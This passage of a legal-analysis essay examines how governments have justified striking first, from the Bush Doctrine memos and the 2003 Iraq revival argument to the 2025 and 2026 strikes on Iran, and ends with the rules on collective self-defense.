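On September 27, 2002, after a reporter raised the question, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld asked his staff whether there was a legal difference between preemption, preventive self-defense and anticipatory self-defense. William Haynes, the Pentagon's general counsel, replied that international law recognized no difference, because all three terms referred to force against an imminent threat. He conceded in *Legal Distinction Between Preemption, Preventive Self-Defense, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2002) that the military's own dictionary distinguished them. He then explained that under the new strategy a threat need not be as imminent if an attack was more likely and would do more harm. On this view, the law still required an imminent threat, but many more threats counted as imminent.

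Haynes had proposed a working test in August. A state could act if it reasonably believed that it would be attacked by terrorists or with weapons of mass destruction, had tried nonmilitary remedies without success, had waited until further delay would unreasonably increase the danger, and used proportional force. He cited American practice in support, including the Cuban quarantine of 1962, the bombing of Libya in 1986 and the missile strikes on Afghanistan in 1998. These precedents are weaker than he suggested, because the United States relied on the Rio Treaty in 1962, and the strikes of 1986 and 1998 followed bombings that had already killed Americans.

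William Taft, the State Department's legal adviser, defended the strategy more cautiously. In a November 2002 memorandum, he wrote that before using force, a state must exhaust peaceful remedies and have overwhelming evidence of an imminent threat. In *Preemption, Iraq, and International Law*, Taft and Buchwald (2003) rejected strikes on a state merely because it "might someday develop an ability and desire to attack." They accepted that judgments of imminence had to take account of hidden weapons, and that a state did not need the Security Council's permission to defend itself. They thought it a mistake to be for or against pre-emption in the abstract, because its legality depended on the facts of each case.

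John Yoo, a senior lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, made a broader argument in the same journal. He wanted imminence to depend on the probability of an attack, the chance that this probability would rise, the prospects of diplomacy and the magnitude of the possible harm. His office had already given the White House similar advice in an October 2002 opinion. *The Egan speech and the Bush Doctrine*, a 2016 Just Security post, quotes the opinion's conclusion that Bush could lawfully attack Iraq even if the probability that Iraq would use weapons of mass destruction against the United States, or give them to terrorists who would, were "relatively low."

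| Question | Taft | Haynes | Yoo and his office |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely must an attack be? | Overwhelming evidence of an imminent threat | A reasonable belief that it will come | Possibly quite unlikely, if the harm would be great enough |
| When may the state act? | When force is necessary, allowing for weapons that give no warning | When more delay would unreasonably increase the danger | Possibly before it knows that its last opportunity is closing |
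| What about peaceful means? | The state must exhaust them | The state must have tried them in vain | Whether diplomacy is practical is one factor |

Yoo's approach resembles a calculation of expected harm, which multiplies the probability of an attack by the damage it would do. A 1 percent chance of an attack that would kill a million people comes to 10,000 expected deaths, the same as a 50 percent chance of an attack that would kill 20,000. If a weapon could do enough damage, almost any probability of attack would justify using force. But if 100 governments each had a 1 percent chance of attacking, a state that followed the calculation would be free to bomb them all, even though about 99 would never have attacked. A full calculation would also count the people those wars would kill.

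It would also have to show that striking first reduces the danger. Cheng and Valaitis (2011), in *Shaping an Obama Doctrine of Preemptive Force*, ran regressions on sixty years of attacks by and on the United States and found that American military action did not observably reduce the total number of attacks. This is weak evidence about any single strike, because governments tend to use force where they already expect trouble, but it does not support the assumption that acting early is safer.

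### The legal case for invading Iraq

On March 20, 2003, as the invasion began, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia each wrote to the Security Council. All three relied on resolutions that the Council had adopted over Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and its aftermath. Their argument, often called the revival argument, runs as follows:

1. In Resolution 678 of November 1990, the Council authorized states to use "all necessary means" to free Kuwait and restore peace and security in the area.
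2. In Resolution 687 of April 1991, it set the terms of a cease-fire, which required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction. The cease-fire suspended the authority to use force but did not end it.
3. A material (serious) breach of those terms revives the authority.
4. In Resolution 1441 of November 2002, the Council unanimously found Iraq in material breach and gave it a last chance to comply, which Iraq did not take.

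Taft gave the same explanation in a speech that day. The excerpts printed in the State Department's *Bush Has Legal Authority to Use Force in Iraq, Adviser Says* (2003) contain only one sentence on self-defense. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and the Preemptive Use of Force Against Iraq* records that Bush claimed a right of self-defense under Article 51. The American letter to the Council also described the invasion as necessary to defend the United States from the threat posed by Iraq, but it did not cite Article 51, and the British and Australian letters did not claim self-defense.

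One likely reason is that the United States needed allies. *Letting the Exception Prove the Rule* (2003), written shortly before the war, points out that an invasion would be difficult without access to bases and airspace in countries such as Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Germany. It adds that many allies were reluctant to help with a war that had no reasonable legal justification. A claim based on the Council's own resolutions was easier for them to accept than a new theory of self-defense.

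### Objections to the revival argument

The argument has some support in practice. American, British and French aircraft bombed Iraq in January 1993, and the UN secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, said the raids had a mandate from the Council. Support had faded by December 1998, when the United States and Britain bombed Iraq again. The Office of Legal Counsel's October 2002 opinion, *Authority of the President to Use Military Force Against Iraq*, acknowledges in a footnote that eight of the Council's fifteen members spoke against those strikes. Both operations were also far smaller than an invasion to remove a government.

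A more basic problem is who may decide that the cease-fire is over. The Office of Legal Counsel treated the cease-fire like a treaty or an armistice, arguing that the United States was a party to it, that whether Iraq had broken it was "an objective fact," and that the injured party could suspend it. But the Security Council had imposed the terms by resolution, and at the end of Resolution 687 it reserved any further steps to itself. Armistice law does not settle the question, because the rules the office cited date from 1907, when a state did not need a legal justification to resume a war.

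Resolution 1441 was a compromise. If Iraq failed to comply, the Council was to meet "to consider the situation." Taft and Buchwald stress that the members agreed only to consider it, so no new decision was necessary. They add that the words "material breach" stayed in the resolution even though French officials had objected to them as a hidden trigger for war. But when the Council voted, the American ambassador assured it that the resolution contained no hidden triggers, and France, Russia and China declared that it did not authorize force automatically. In March 2003, the United States, Britain and Spain sought another resolution but gave up when they could not get it passed. Taft and Buchwald reply that this failure did not reduce the authority the Council had already given.

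That reply would be persuasive if the earlier authority had been clear. Without that clarity, it is much harder to argue that the Council had already authorized an invasion when most of its members were refusing to authorize one.

Even a successful revival argument would have given the Bush Doctrine little support. The Office of Legal Counsel itself noted that Iraq was unusual because the Security Council had both authorized force and established a cease-fire. It wrote that violations of Council resolutions in other cases generally lead to court cases or diplomatic trouble. A government could not use the argument to justify bombing another country's weapons program unless the Council had once authorized force against that country.

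### The British attorney general's advice

Lord Goldsmith, the British attorney general, considered both the doctrine and the resolutions in confidential advice to Prime Minister Tony Blair on March 7, 2003. He accepted that a state may use proportionate force against an imminent attack. But he told Blair that international law did not recognize the broader right to use force against future dangers that the United States was arguing for.

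Goldsmith thought the safest course was to get a new resolution. He accepted that a "reasonable case" could be made that Resolution 1441 revived the old authority without a further decision, but warned that a court might well disagree. The case would also need strong factual evidence that Iraq had failed to cooperate. He said he knew of no other state that supported the American view that each state could judge a breach for itself. He added that removing Iraq's government could not be the purpose of the war, although it might be a necessary result of disarming the country.

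Ten days later, he told Parliament in a short written answer that the authority to use force had revived, but left out these doubts. Taft cited the British conclusion as support for his own. The public did not see the full advice until 2005. The Foreign Office's senior lawyers had considered an invasion unlawful without a new resolution, and one of them, Elizabeth Wilmshurst, resigned over the invasion.

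Goldsmith's advice is unusually good evidence against the doctrine. The British government wanted to join the war, so he had a strong reason to use the American theory if he thought it was legally defensible. He also wrote in private, so he did not need to placate other governments.

### From 2006 to 2016

After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles of the weapons Iraq was supposed to have. This discredited the evidence for the war more than the legal theory, but the theory depends on such evidence. A state that acts on another state's suspected capabilities, rather than on visible preparations for an attack, has to rely heavily on secret intelligence.

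The Bush administration nevertheless kept the doctrine in its March 2006 strategy. It wrote that "we do not rule out the use of force before attacks occur," and repeated that uncertainty about the time and place of an attack would not necessarily prevent action. (Deeks attributes this passage to the 2002 strategy, which does not contain it.) In the new version, the administration tied the claim to long-standing principles of self-defense and said it preferred diplomacy.

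President Barack Obama's strategy of May 2010 left out the doctrine of pre-emption. His administration reserved the right to act alone if necessary but said it would seek to "adhere to standards that govern the use of force." This changed US policy, but the administration did not formally declare the earlier legal theory wrong.

In 2016, the State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, endorsed the Bethlehem factors. Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who had run the Office of Legal Counsel under Bush, thought Egan's position was virtually the same as the Bush Doctrine. A Just Security post that year disputes this by distinguishing targets that have attacked before from those that have not. Al-Qaeda had already shown it was willing to attack the United States, so the only uncertainty was when it would do so again. The Bush administration had also claimed a right to strike states and groups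 that had never attacked and might never be able to.

The distinction is sound but has a weak point. Britain and the United States both claimed individual self-defense against the Islamic State group in Syria, though by the post's account the group had probably not yet attacked Britain and had not recently mounted an armed attack specifically against the United States. The post answers that the group had left little doubt about its intentions by attacking many of their allies and killing their citizens. Few governments with a suspicious weapons program have a comparable record.

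### Did the doctrine fail?

The argument that the Bush Doctrine did not change the law rests on what states said and what they avoided saying. Britain's attorney general rejected the doctrine in private, and the three governments that invaded Iraq did not rely on it in their letters to the Security Council. The UN reports of 2004 and 2005 reserved threats that are not imminent for the Council, and the Non-Aligned Movement took an even stricter view. Just Security's 2026 analysis of the war with Iran says that the United States has never adopted a theory of preventive self-defense. That is hard to reconcile with the 2002 National Security Strategy or the Justice Department's opinion. The claim is more accurate if it covers only the legal justifications that the United States has given other governments for its own uses of force.

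The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Illegal?* (2003) conceded that the invasion of Iraq was illegal but suggested that such an act could be "a means of changing the law." However, the United States announced a right to preventive force in a policy document, then defended the invasion mainly as enforcement of earlier Security Council resolutions. Other governments therefore had good reason to treat the doctrine as an American policy they were free to reject.

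FindLaw predicted early on that the Iraq war would prove too costly to repeat, making international law "the long-term winner." The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026 make that prediction look too confident, but the imminence standard survived. In March 2026, senators still asked the director of national intelligence whether Iran had posed an imminent threat. Feith (2026), the Pentagon's policy chief under Bush, complained that they were asking the wrong question. The State Department's lawyers defended the Iran war mainly as part of a continuing conflict.

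The case that the doctrine loosened the law rests on the meaning of "imminent." In 2002, the idea that a state could act without knowing the time or place of an attack was controversial. By 2017, the American, British and Australian governments had all accepted versions of it. Deeks reports that Japan has also considered striking North Korea first if it has strong evidence of a planned missile attack. She also cites the British lawyer Christopher Greenwood's view that an attack with weapons of mass destruction can be imminent when a conventional one would not be. The Bush administration was not solely responsible for this change, since terrorist attacks would have challenged the old idea of imminence in any case.

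Both verdicts are partly right, because they concern different targets. There is little evidence that states have accepted preventive force against another state's weapons program. A few influential governments now openly accept force against armed groups that have already attacked, even when much about the next attack is uncertain, but they are too few to make a general custom. Their definitions of imminence do not clearly limit this flexibility to armed groups, so a government could apply the same factors to a hostile state's nuclear program and call the threat imminent without mentioning the Bush Doctrine.

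## What have states claimed when they struck first since 2003?

In June 2025, Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites and told the Security Council that it faced an imminent threat. The United States has come to rely on imminence much less. When it killed an Iranian general in 2020 and went to war with Iran in 2026, its officials spoke publicly of coming attacks, but they later based their legal case mainly on past attacks.

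### The killing of Qassem Soleimani, 2020

On January 3, 2020, an American drone strike near Baghdad's airport killed Qassem Soleimani, who commanded the foreign operations of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. President Trump and his secretary of state said Soleimani had been planning imminent attacks on Americans, but they published no proof.

In its Article 51 letter five days later, the United States gave a different reason. It said the strike was a response to a series of attacks in recent months by Iran and militias it backed, and was meant to deter more of them. The State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), a memorandum about the later war, lists some of these attacks. In December 2019, for example, militias aligned with Iran fired rockets that killed an American contractor in Iraq.

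Past attacks are easier to prove than future ones because they leave casualties and wreckage, which a government can point to without revealing its intelligence. They also fit the words "if an armed attack occurs." But retaliation is unlawful, so a government that relies on past attacks must still show that force was necessary to stop the next one, and a general wish to deter an enemy is not enough to show this.

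### Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 2022

President Vladimir Putin cited Article 51 when he announced the invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022, and Russia sent his speech to the Security Council as its report. He claimed to be defending Donetsk and Luhansk, two breakaway regions of eastern Ukraine that Russia had recognized as states three days earlier. He also warned that NATO was moving closer to Russia's borders and that a clash with hostile forces was only a matter of time. To support his case, he accused Ukraine of committing genocide against ethnic Russians in the east, an allegation D'Alessandra calls baseless.

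Russia's claim of collective self-defense failed because nearly every other government regarded Donetsk and Luhansk as parts of Ukraine, so there was no separate state to defend. Russia's warning about NATO was an argument for preventive force, since a clash that is "only a matter of time" may be years away.

Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution against the invasion. On March 2, the General Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to deplore Russia's "aggression" as a violation of Article 2(4). Only Belarus, Eritrea, North Korea and Syria voted with Russia. The vote shows that most governments will not accept a claim of self-defense just because a state has reported one to the Council. But they could reject Russia's claim because its facts were false, so the vote does not show how they would judge self-defense against a real imminent attack.

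### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

On June 13, 2025, Israel began twelve days of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, air defenses, military leaders and scientists. In *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025* (2025), its UN ambassador, Danny Danon, sent the Security Council Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar's official explanation of the strikes. Sa'ar wrote that Iran had accelerated secret work on a nuclear weapon and planned to build 10,000 ballistic missiles within three years. He called this an "existential and imminent threat." He also cited the hundreds of missiles Iran had fired at Israel in April and October 2024, attacks by armed groups that Iran supported, and an "ongoing armed conflict" between the two countries.

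Sa'ar described the operation as "the last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons." Despite the similar wording, the last-window test concerns the last chance to stop an attack, rather than the last chance to stop a state from getting a weapon. In his letter, Sa'ar also referred to imminent missile attacks, which would fit the test better, but he gave no date, target or plan for them.

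On June 22, 2025, American aircraft bombed nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. That day, acting American ambassador Dorothy Shea told the Security Council that the aims were to dismantle Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and to aid Israel in collective self-defense (*Remarks by Ambassador Dorothy Shea at a UNSC Briefing*, 2025). The US Mission to the UN's *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (2025) repeated the claim of collective self-defense and added that the strike had advanced "vital United States interests," which are not a legal ground for force.

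Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer who helped draft Article 51 letters, criticized the U.S. letter on Iran in Just Security's *Assessing the U.S. Article 51 Letter for the Attack on Iran* (2025), mainly for not identifying the Iranian armed attack on Israel that was supposed to justify American help.

Iran's UN ambassador, Amir Saeid Iravani, answered the American letter point by point in *Letter dated 30 June 2025* (2025). He wrote that neither Israel nor the United States had been the victim of an armed attack. He pointed out that the next round of nuclear talks had been scheduled for June 15, two days after Israel struck, and that the Security Council had condemned the attack on the Osirak reactor in 1981. He also claimed that the International Court of Justice had consistently ruled out force against potential future threats.

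Parts of this reply go too far. Iran had fired missiles at Israel twice in 2024, and the Court has deliberately left open whether a state may respond to an imminent attack. But Iravani was right that a weapons program is not itself an armed attack. Sa'ar cited a finding by the IAEA's board that Iran had broken its inspection agreement, while Iravani said the agency had found no evidence of a weapons program. Even a proven breach of an inspection agreement would not give other states a right to use force.

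### The American letter of March 2026

The second war began on February 28, 2026, with strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. D'Alessandra sorts the American explanations into three groups: protecting Iranian protesters from massacre, changing the regime, and self-defense. Protecting protesters is hard to reconcile with the timing, because the killing of protesters had peaked a month earlier. Changing another country's government is not a lawful reason to use force.

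The United States reported to the Security Council ten days after the war began. In the US Mission to the UN's *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026), Ambassador Michael Waltz made four main claims:

- The operation was "the latest stage in the ongoing international armed conflict" that the United States had reported in June 2025.
- The United States was defending both itself and Israel.
- Any judgment of how imminent and grave the threat was had to take account of Iran's conduct since 1979.
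- The United States had tried peaceful measures and exhausted them.

Israel sent its own letter the same day. Meletis (2026) reports that both governments relied on Article 51 and described Iran's nuclear and missile programs in detail.

On April 21, the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, gave a fuller account in the memorandum *Operation Epic Fury and International Law*. The department posted it on its website but, unusually, did not send it to the media, according to The Algemeiner's *US Legal Adviser Says Iran War Justified by Tehran's 'Aggression' Over Decades* (2026). Finucane replied to the letter in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) and to the memorandum in a later article on the same site.

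### A war that never ended

In the State Department memorandum, Rubinstein argues mainly that the United States did not start a new war in February 2026, because Iran, Israel and the United States had been in an armed conflict for years, and at least since June 2025. He says the ceasefire that month only paused the fighting, because all sides kept preparing for more and the pause lacked "stability" and "permanence." He concludes that a state in a continuing conflict does not have to show again that an attack is imminent, or that force is necessary and proportionate.

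Israel takes the same position. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) write in *The Legality of Operation Roaring Lion* (2026) that Iran started the conflict and waged it for years, directly and through armed groups.

Finucane's simplest objection in Just Security is that the administration had already said the war was over. Trump announced its "Official END" in June 2025, and in October the State Department listed the war between Iran and Israel among eight he had ended. If the war had continued, Trump would also have broken the American law that gives a president 60 days to end hostilities Congress has not authorized.

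A more basic objection is that Rubinstein confuses the law on conduct in war with the law on starting one. He takes his test for when a conflict ends from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which uses it to decide how long the Geneva Conventions apply and takes no position on who may lawfully use force. A conflict in that sense can begin with the capture of a single soldier. Finucane gives the example of Russia and Ukraine, which had been in an armed conflict since 2014, though nobody would accept that this made Russia's 2022 invasion lawful.

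This objection is very strong. The Red Cross test is broad so that prisoners and civilians keep their protection during uneasy pauses in the fighting. It would be perverse if a rule meant to protect people also extended a government's right to attack.

To justify dropping the usual limits, Rubinstein relies mainly on Brian Egan's 2016 argument that a state lawfully fighting an armed group need not keep reassessing whether an attack is imminent. Rubinstein applies this argument to a war against another state and extends it to necessity and proportionality. Finucane notes that the American government said in its 2016 report on the use of force that necessity and proportionality still apply during an armed conflict when force could affect other states' rights.

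Rubinstein adds that the strikes would pass both tests anyway, because Iran still posed a serious threat and negotiations had failed. But Omani mediators said shortly before the war that technical talks would continue the following week. Finucane points out that the United States had abandoned a working nuclear agreement in 2018.

### Who attacked first?

Even a continuing war counts as self-defense only if it began with an armed attack by the other side. The State Department's list of such attacks goes back to the 1979 seizure of the US embassy in Tehran. It includes the 1983 bombing that killed 241 American service members in Lebanon and well over 100 attacks on American personnel and facilities in Iraq and Syria between 2021 and 2024.

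Armed groups carried out most of these attacks, so the United States has to connect the attacks to Iran. Under the Nicaragua judgment, supplying weapons is not enough, but substantial involvement in a group's attack can be. Rubinstein says that Iran directed some of the attacks and took part in others. Finucane replies that Rubinstein does not show how the attacks on Americans, apart from the embassy seizure, can be attributed to Iran.

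Iran itself plainly carried out the 2024 missile attacks on Israel, and they were large enough to count as armed attacks. But the first followed a deadly Israeli strike on an Iranian government building in Damascus, and Iran said the second responded to the killings of a Hamas official in Tehran and an Iranian general in Lebanon. Israel sees its strikes as responses to years of attacks by groups Iran supports, so it is difficult to say who was defending against whom. In any case, both missile attacks were long over by February 2026, and Rubinstein identifies no Iranian attack on either country between the ceasefire of June 2025 and the new war.

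### Why the United States stopped relying on imminence

In March, Waltz had mentioned the imminence of the threat. Six weeks later, Rubinstein wrote in his memorandum that his government was not relying on "a theory of imminence" to justify the war. He treated the danger from Iran's weapons only as context for a war that he said was already under way.

The evidence for an imminent attack was poor. In Just Security, Finucane cites members of Congress who had seen the intelligence and found no sign of such a threat. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said shortly before the war that Iran was "not enriching right now." On March 17, the director of the National Counterterrorism Center resigned, writing that "Iran posed no imminent threat to our nation."

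As in the Soleimani case, the United States shifted its justification from a future danger to past events. This left it without a claim of anticipatory self-defense for other governments to accept or reject. The shift did not prove that officials had lied about the danger, because a government can have several reasons for a strike.

### The last chance before a bomb

In a footnote, however, the memorandum makes a very broad claim about striking first. Rubinstein argues that self-defense cannot require a state to wait until an enemy has a nuclear missile ready to launch. The "last effective opportunity" to protect civilians from Iran "or other rogue regime" would come "before it obtains a nuclear weapon and the ability to attack with it."

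The military reasoning is sound, because attacking a hostile government that already has nuclear missiles may provoke the very strike the attacker fears. But the legal argument, which is close to the Bush Doctrine, does not require evidence that Iran had decided to use a bomb, or even to build one. It also sets no earliest date for a strike, since any time before a country gets the bomb is "before it obtains" one.

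Earlier American statements, including the one about Osirak in 1981, support the opposite view. Finucane adds that in the 1990s, when the International Court of Justice was preparing an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the United States told the judges that even a threat to use such weapons might be lawful, depending on the circumstances. The Court declined to treat mere possession as an unlawful threat. If having a bomb is not an unlawful threat, it is hard to see how trying to get one could be an armed attack.

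Rubinstein also did not need the footnote, because he had said he was not relying on imminence. The footnote is best read as an argument the United States wants to keep available.

### The best case for the strikes

Ken Watkin, formerly the Canadian military's senior lawyer, gives the most careful defense, in Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026). He agrees that the war continued an existing conflict, but his version avoids some of the memorandum's weaknesses. He argues that:

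1. Lawyers should judge Iran's attacks since 2019 together, since a series of small attacks can amount to an armed attack.
2. Iran's massive support for the groups that carried them out makes it substantially involved, even if it did not control them.
3. A ceasefire suspends a conflict without ending it, so the right of self-defense survives a pause.
4. Necessity and proportionality continue to apply throughout the conflict, and they limit the defender's overall goals.

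The fourth point makes Watkin's argument better than Rubinstein's. He asks whether the war was a necessary and proportionate answer to the threat, not whether Iran was about to launch a particular attack. He admits that the American case is weakest here, because the administration's aims were unclear and kept changing. Trump had said in 2025 that the strikes "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's nuclear program, so the government needed to explain what had changed. Removing the remaining nuclear and missile threat would be easier to justify than changing the regime or forcing Iran to surrender.

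The American law professors Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie make a similar argument in an article republished by JINSA, a Washington think tank. They consider the continuing conflict a "more compelling" justification than imminence, partly because the administration could not easily prove imminence without releasing secret intelligence.

Others defend the strikes as a response to an imminent threat. *Legal Position* (2026), by the Jerusalem Institute of Justice, an Israeli advocacy group, calls them "preemptive self-defense." Charles Dunlap, a retired American general and military lawyer, argues in *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) that imminence now depends on context as well as time. He stresses the scale of a nuclear attack and the state of Iran's defenses. Iran had about 970 pounds of highly enriched uranium before the 2025 strikes,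 and inspectors could no longer be certain where it was. The earlier war had destroyed more than 70 of Iran's main air defense and radar units, but Iran was trying to buy replacements. An attack in 2026 would therefore be easier, and probably kill fewer civilians, than a later one.

Dunlap cites Rubio's warning that within "a year or a year and a half" Iran would have so many missiles and drones that nobody could stop it. This supports his view that the opportunity to act was closing, but it also suggests that the United States had months left for diplomacy. The closing opportunity was a chance to weaken Iran easily. Dunlap describes ways Iran might one day use a bomb, such as hiding it on a ship, but he identifies no Iranian plan to do so.

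Watkin's argument is the better of the two, although it depends on treating about eight months without an identified attack as a pause. It also resembles the revival argument of 2003, but in that case the Security Council had at least authorized the original war.

### How other governments responded

Many governments criticized or supported the war without saying whether it was lawful. The table separates legal judgments from other reactions. It draws on Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) for the first day and Watkin's survey for the following days.

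| Response | Governments |
|---|---|
| Called the strikes unlawful | Iran, Russia, Spain, and later Canada |
| Opposed them, according to Watkin, who does not give each government's reasons | China, Italy, Switzerland, and later France |
| Supported them | Australia, Ukraine, and at first Canada |
| Avoided the legal question | United Kingdom, France and Germany, in a joint statement on the first day |

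The operation's supporters added little to the legal case for it. Canada and Australia, in almost the same words, backed the United States in "acting to prevent Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon." Neither mentioned self-defense in that sentence. They endorsed a preventive aim, whereas the American lawyers claimed to be continuing an old war. Prime Minister Mark Carney of Canada later said that the operation was "inconsistent with international law," though he still favored keeping Iran from getting the bomb.

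The British, French and German leaders said only that they had not taken part, were in contact with their partners and were committed to regional stability. Britain had responded similarly to the American strikes of June 2025. Britain at first refused to support the new attacks. After an attack on its base in Cyprus, it let the United States use British bases for "specific and limited defensive action" against missile sites involved in strikes on its allies in the region. Britain based this position on attacks that had already occurred, so it does not endorse the first strike.

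Non-governmental legal opinion was more critical. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the strikes violated the Charter, and so did the president of the American Society of International Law in the society's *Presidential Statement Regarding the Use of Force Against Iran* (2026).

### Two votes on March 11

Iran responded to the strikes by attacking Israel and several neighboring countries. On March 11, the Security Council voted on two draft resolutions (Mishra 2026, *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails*).

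| Draft | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain's, condemning Iran's attacks on six Gulf states and Jordan | 13 | 0 | 2 (China, Russia) | Adopted |
| Russia's, urging all parties to stop fighting | 4 | 2 | 9 | Failed |

The first draft became the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2817 (2026)*. China objected that it did not fully reflect the "root cause" of the crisis. According to RTHK's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attack on Gulf* (2026), China, Pakistan and Somalia joined Russia in voting for the second draft, while the United States and Latvia opposed it. Latvia's ambassador agreed with the second draft's goals but refused to support a text from a country that was itself violating the Charter in Ukraine.

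Neither vote decided whether the American and Israeli strikes were lawful. A government could condemn Iran's attacks on its neighbors and still think Iran was the original victim, because any right Iran had to fight back against the United States and Israel would not extend to countries that had not attacked it. The Russian draft named no country, so voting against it did not imply support for the strikes.

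Iran said that it was aiming at American bases in the Gulf. The use of these bases matters because, under the General Assembly's 1974 definition, a state commits aggression if it lets another state use its territory for an act of aggression. At a later Security Council meeting, summarized in the United Nations' *Implement Peace Deal Now, Speakers Urge, as Security Council Meets* (2026), Kuwait's delegate said that his country had not allowed attacks from its territory. Bahrain's foreign minister said that Iran had launched 808 missile and drone attacks on his country and had deliberately hit civilian sites.

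### Legal disputes after the April ceasefire

The violence and the legal arguments continued after a ceasefire in April. The United States attacked neutral ships to enforce a blockade of Iran. Finucane and Ingber (2026) argue in *Blockade and Article 2(4) of the UN Charter* that these attacks point to American violations of the Charter against four countries. The traditional law of blockade lets a state at war stop neutral ships, but the Charter also protects countries that have attacked nobody. The claim of a continuing war with Iran therefore affects states that have no part in it.

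In late June, drones struck two merchant ships in or near the Strait of Hormuz. The United States blamed Iran and bombed Iranian military sites on the coast, and Iran said it targeted American bases in Kuwait and Bahrain in response. Russia told the Security Council that Iran was using its right of self-defense, but the United States rejected that claim.

Iran also filed an arbitration claim in The Hague in February or March over the strikes of June 2025, according to VOI's *Iran Files Lawsuit Against the US to Arbitrate Court* (2026). INP's *Iran moves international tribunal against US attacks on its nuclear site* (2026) reports that the case relies on the Algiers Accords, the 1981 agreement that ended the embassy hostage crisis. The United States promised in those accords not to intervene in Iran's internal affairs, so a tribunal might rule on that promise without interpreting Article 51.

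Neither side has changed its basic position. The IDF's legal explanation, last updated in September 2026, still describes the campaign as part of an existing war. In November, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote that future risks alone do not justify self-defense, as EconoTimes' *Iran's Araghchi Challenges U.S. Legal Case for Feb. 28 Strikes* (2026) reports.

### A wider right, or a way around it?

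In its 2025 letter, Israel tried to widen anticipatory self-defense. Sa'ar claimed openly that a state may strike when it has its last chance to stop an enemy from getting nuclear weapons. Even the governments friendliest to Israel mostly praised the goal without addressing the legal argument. If many governments had accepted that argument, their acceptance would be important evidence of a new rule.

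The United States has mainly avoided the limits on anticipatory self-defense by claiming that a war was already under way. A government already at war does not have to predict an attack, and on Rubinstein's view it does not have to prove that force is still necessary. This argument could weaken the ban on force more than a broad definition of imminence would. India and Pakistan, for example, fought for four days in May 2025 and then stopped. If either decided that the conflict had never ended, it could attack again without evidence of a new threat, and the other could claim the same right.

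In Just Security, Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen discuss more open departures from the existing rules, such as treating some strikes as illegal but ethically justified, or recognizing a right of self-preservation against threats to a state's existence. Under either approach, governments would at least have to argue about the danger they fear, rather than about old attacks, as the continuing-conflict theory allows.

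That theory works only against an enemy with a record of violence. A government that fears a country, a company or a new weapon with no such record would have to show that an attack was imminent or defend something like Rubinstein's footnote.

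## Can a coalition lawfully act first?

Partners can supply aircraft, intelligence and political support to a government with a weak claim to strike first, but they cannot add to its legal right. Unless the Security Council has authorized force, a coalition needs at least one member with its own right of self-defense, and the others may act only to help that member. If ten governments fear a foreign weapons program but none of them faces an armed attack, acting together gives them no additional right to bomb it.

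In the Nicaragua case, the United States said it was defending El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica. The ICJ ruled in 1986 that collective self-defense still requires an armed attack on the state being defended. It found that Nicaragua had made no such attack, so the American measures would have been unlawful even if they had been strictly necessary and proportionate. A defense treaty does not remove the requirement of an armed attack. According to Graham's manual, such a treaty must be consistent with Article 51, and states can defend one another without any treaty or common border.

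States that rely on another state's right of self-defense are also bound by the limits of that right. In the earlier example of Vesta's planned missile attack, suppose Orland asks two allies for help. The allies may attack the missiles if Orland may. If one ally also bombs Vesta's shipyards because it fears Vesta's navy, Orland's right does not cover those raids, since they do nothing to stop the missiles.

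Under the last-window test, allies can delay the date on which force becomes lawful. Suppose that Orland, acting alone, would have to strike in November because 22 missiles would get through if it waited for the launch in December. If its allies lend it interceptors that can stop those 22, it can defend itself effectively in December, so the coalition has to wait a month longer than Orland would have alone.

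### Declaring an attack and asking for help

The ICJ requires the victim to declare that it has been attacked and to request help, so no other state may step in "on the basis of its own assessment of the situation." The American activities against Nicaragua began in 1981, but El Salvador did not publicly call itself a victim or announce that it had asked for help until August 1984, after Nicaragua had sued. The judges treated these dates as evidence that El Salvador had not believed it was under attack, though they drew no strict legal conclusion from them. The Court rejected the American plea of collective self-defense by twelve votes to three, according to its summary of the case.

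The requirement of a request has found more support than the requirement of a declaration. In *The ‘additional’ criteria for collective self-defence*, the law professor James Green found no claim of collective self-defense that lacked a request, though he had not yet surveyed every case. Graham's manual later reported the same. Green found almost no formal declarations. When Iraq sought help against the Islamic State group in 2014, it described the group's atrocities but did not formally declare an armed attack. Most of the states that came to its aid mentioned only the request. The Court also mentioned only the request in its judgments of 2003 and 2005.

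Both conditions are hard to apply when no attack has happened. The judges reasoned that the victim is the state most directly aware of an attack. That is true of an invasion, but an ally with better satellites or spies may be the first to discover a plan. The sensible adaptation is for the threatened state to examine the evidence, decide for itself that an attack is imminent, and ask for help before anyone strikes. Otherwise, a powerful ally could start a war in the name of a small country that would rather negotiate.

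It is unclear whether the law allows even this. Article 51 mentions individual and collective self-defense together, which suggests that if a state may forestall an imminent attack, other states may help it. However, the Court wrote in paragraph 232 that collective self-defense "presupposes that an armed attack has occurred." It probably did not mean to settle the question there, since it had left open whether states may use force against imminent attacks. Chatham House (2005), a British think tank, published principles on self-defense that support force against an imminent attack, but they deal only with individual self-defense.

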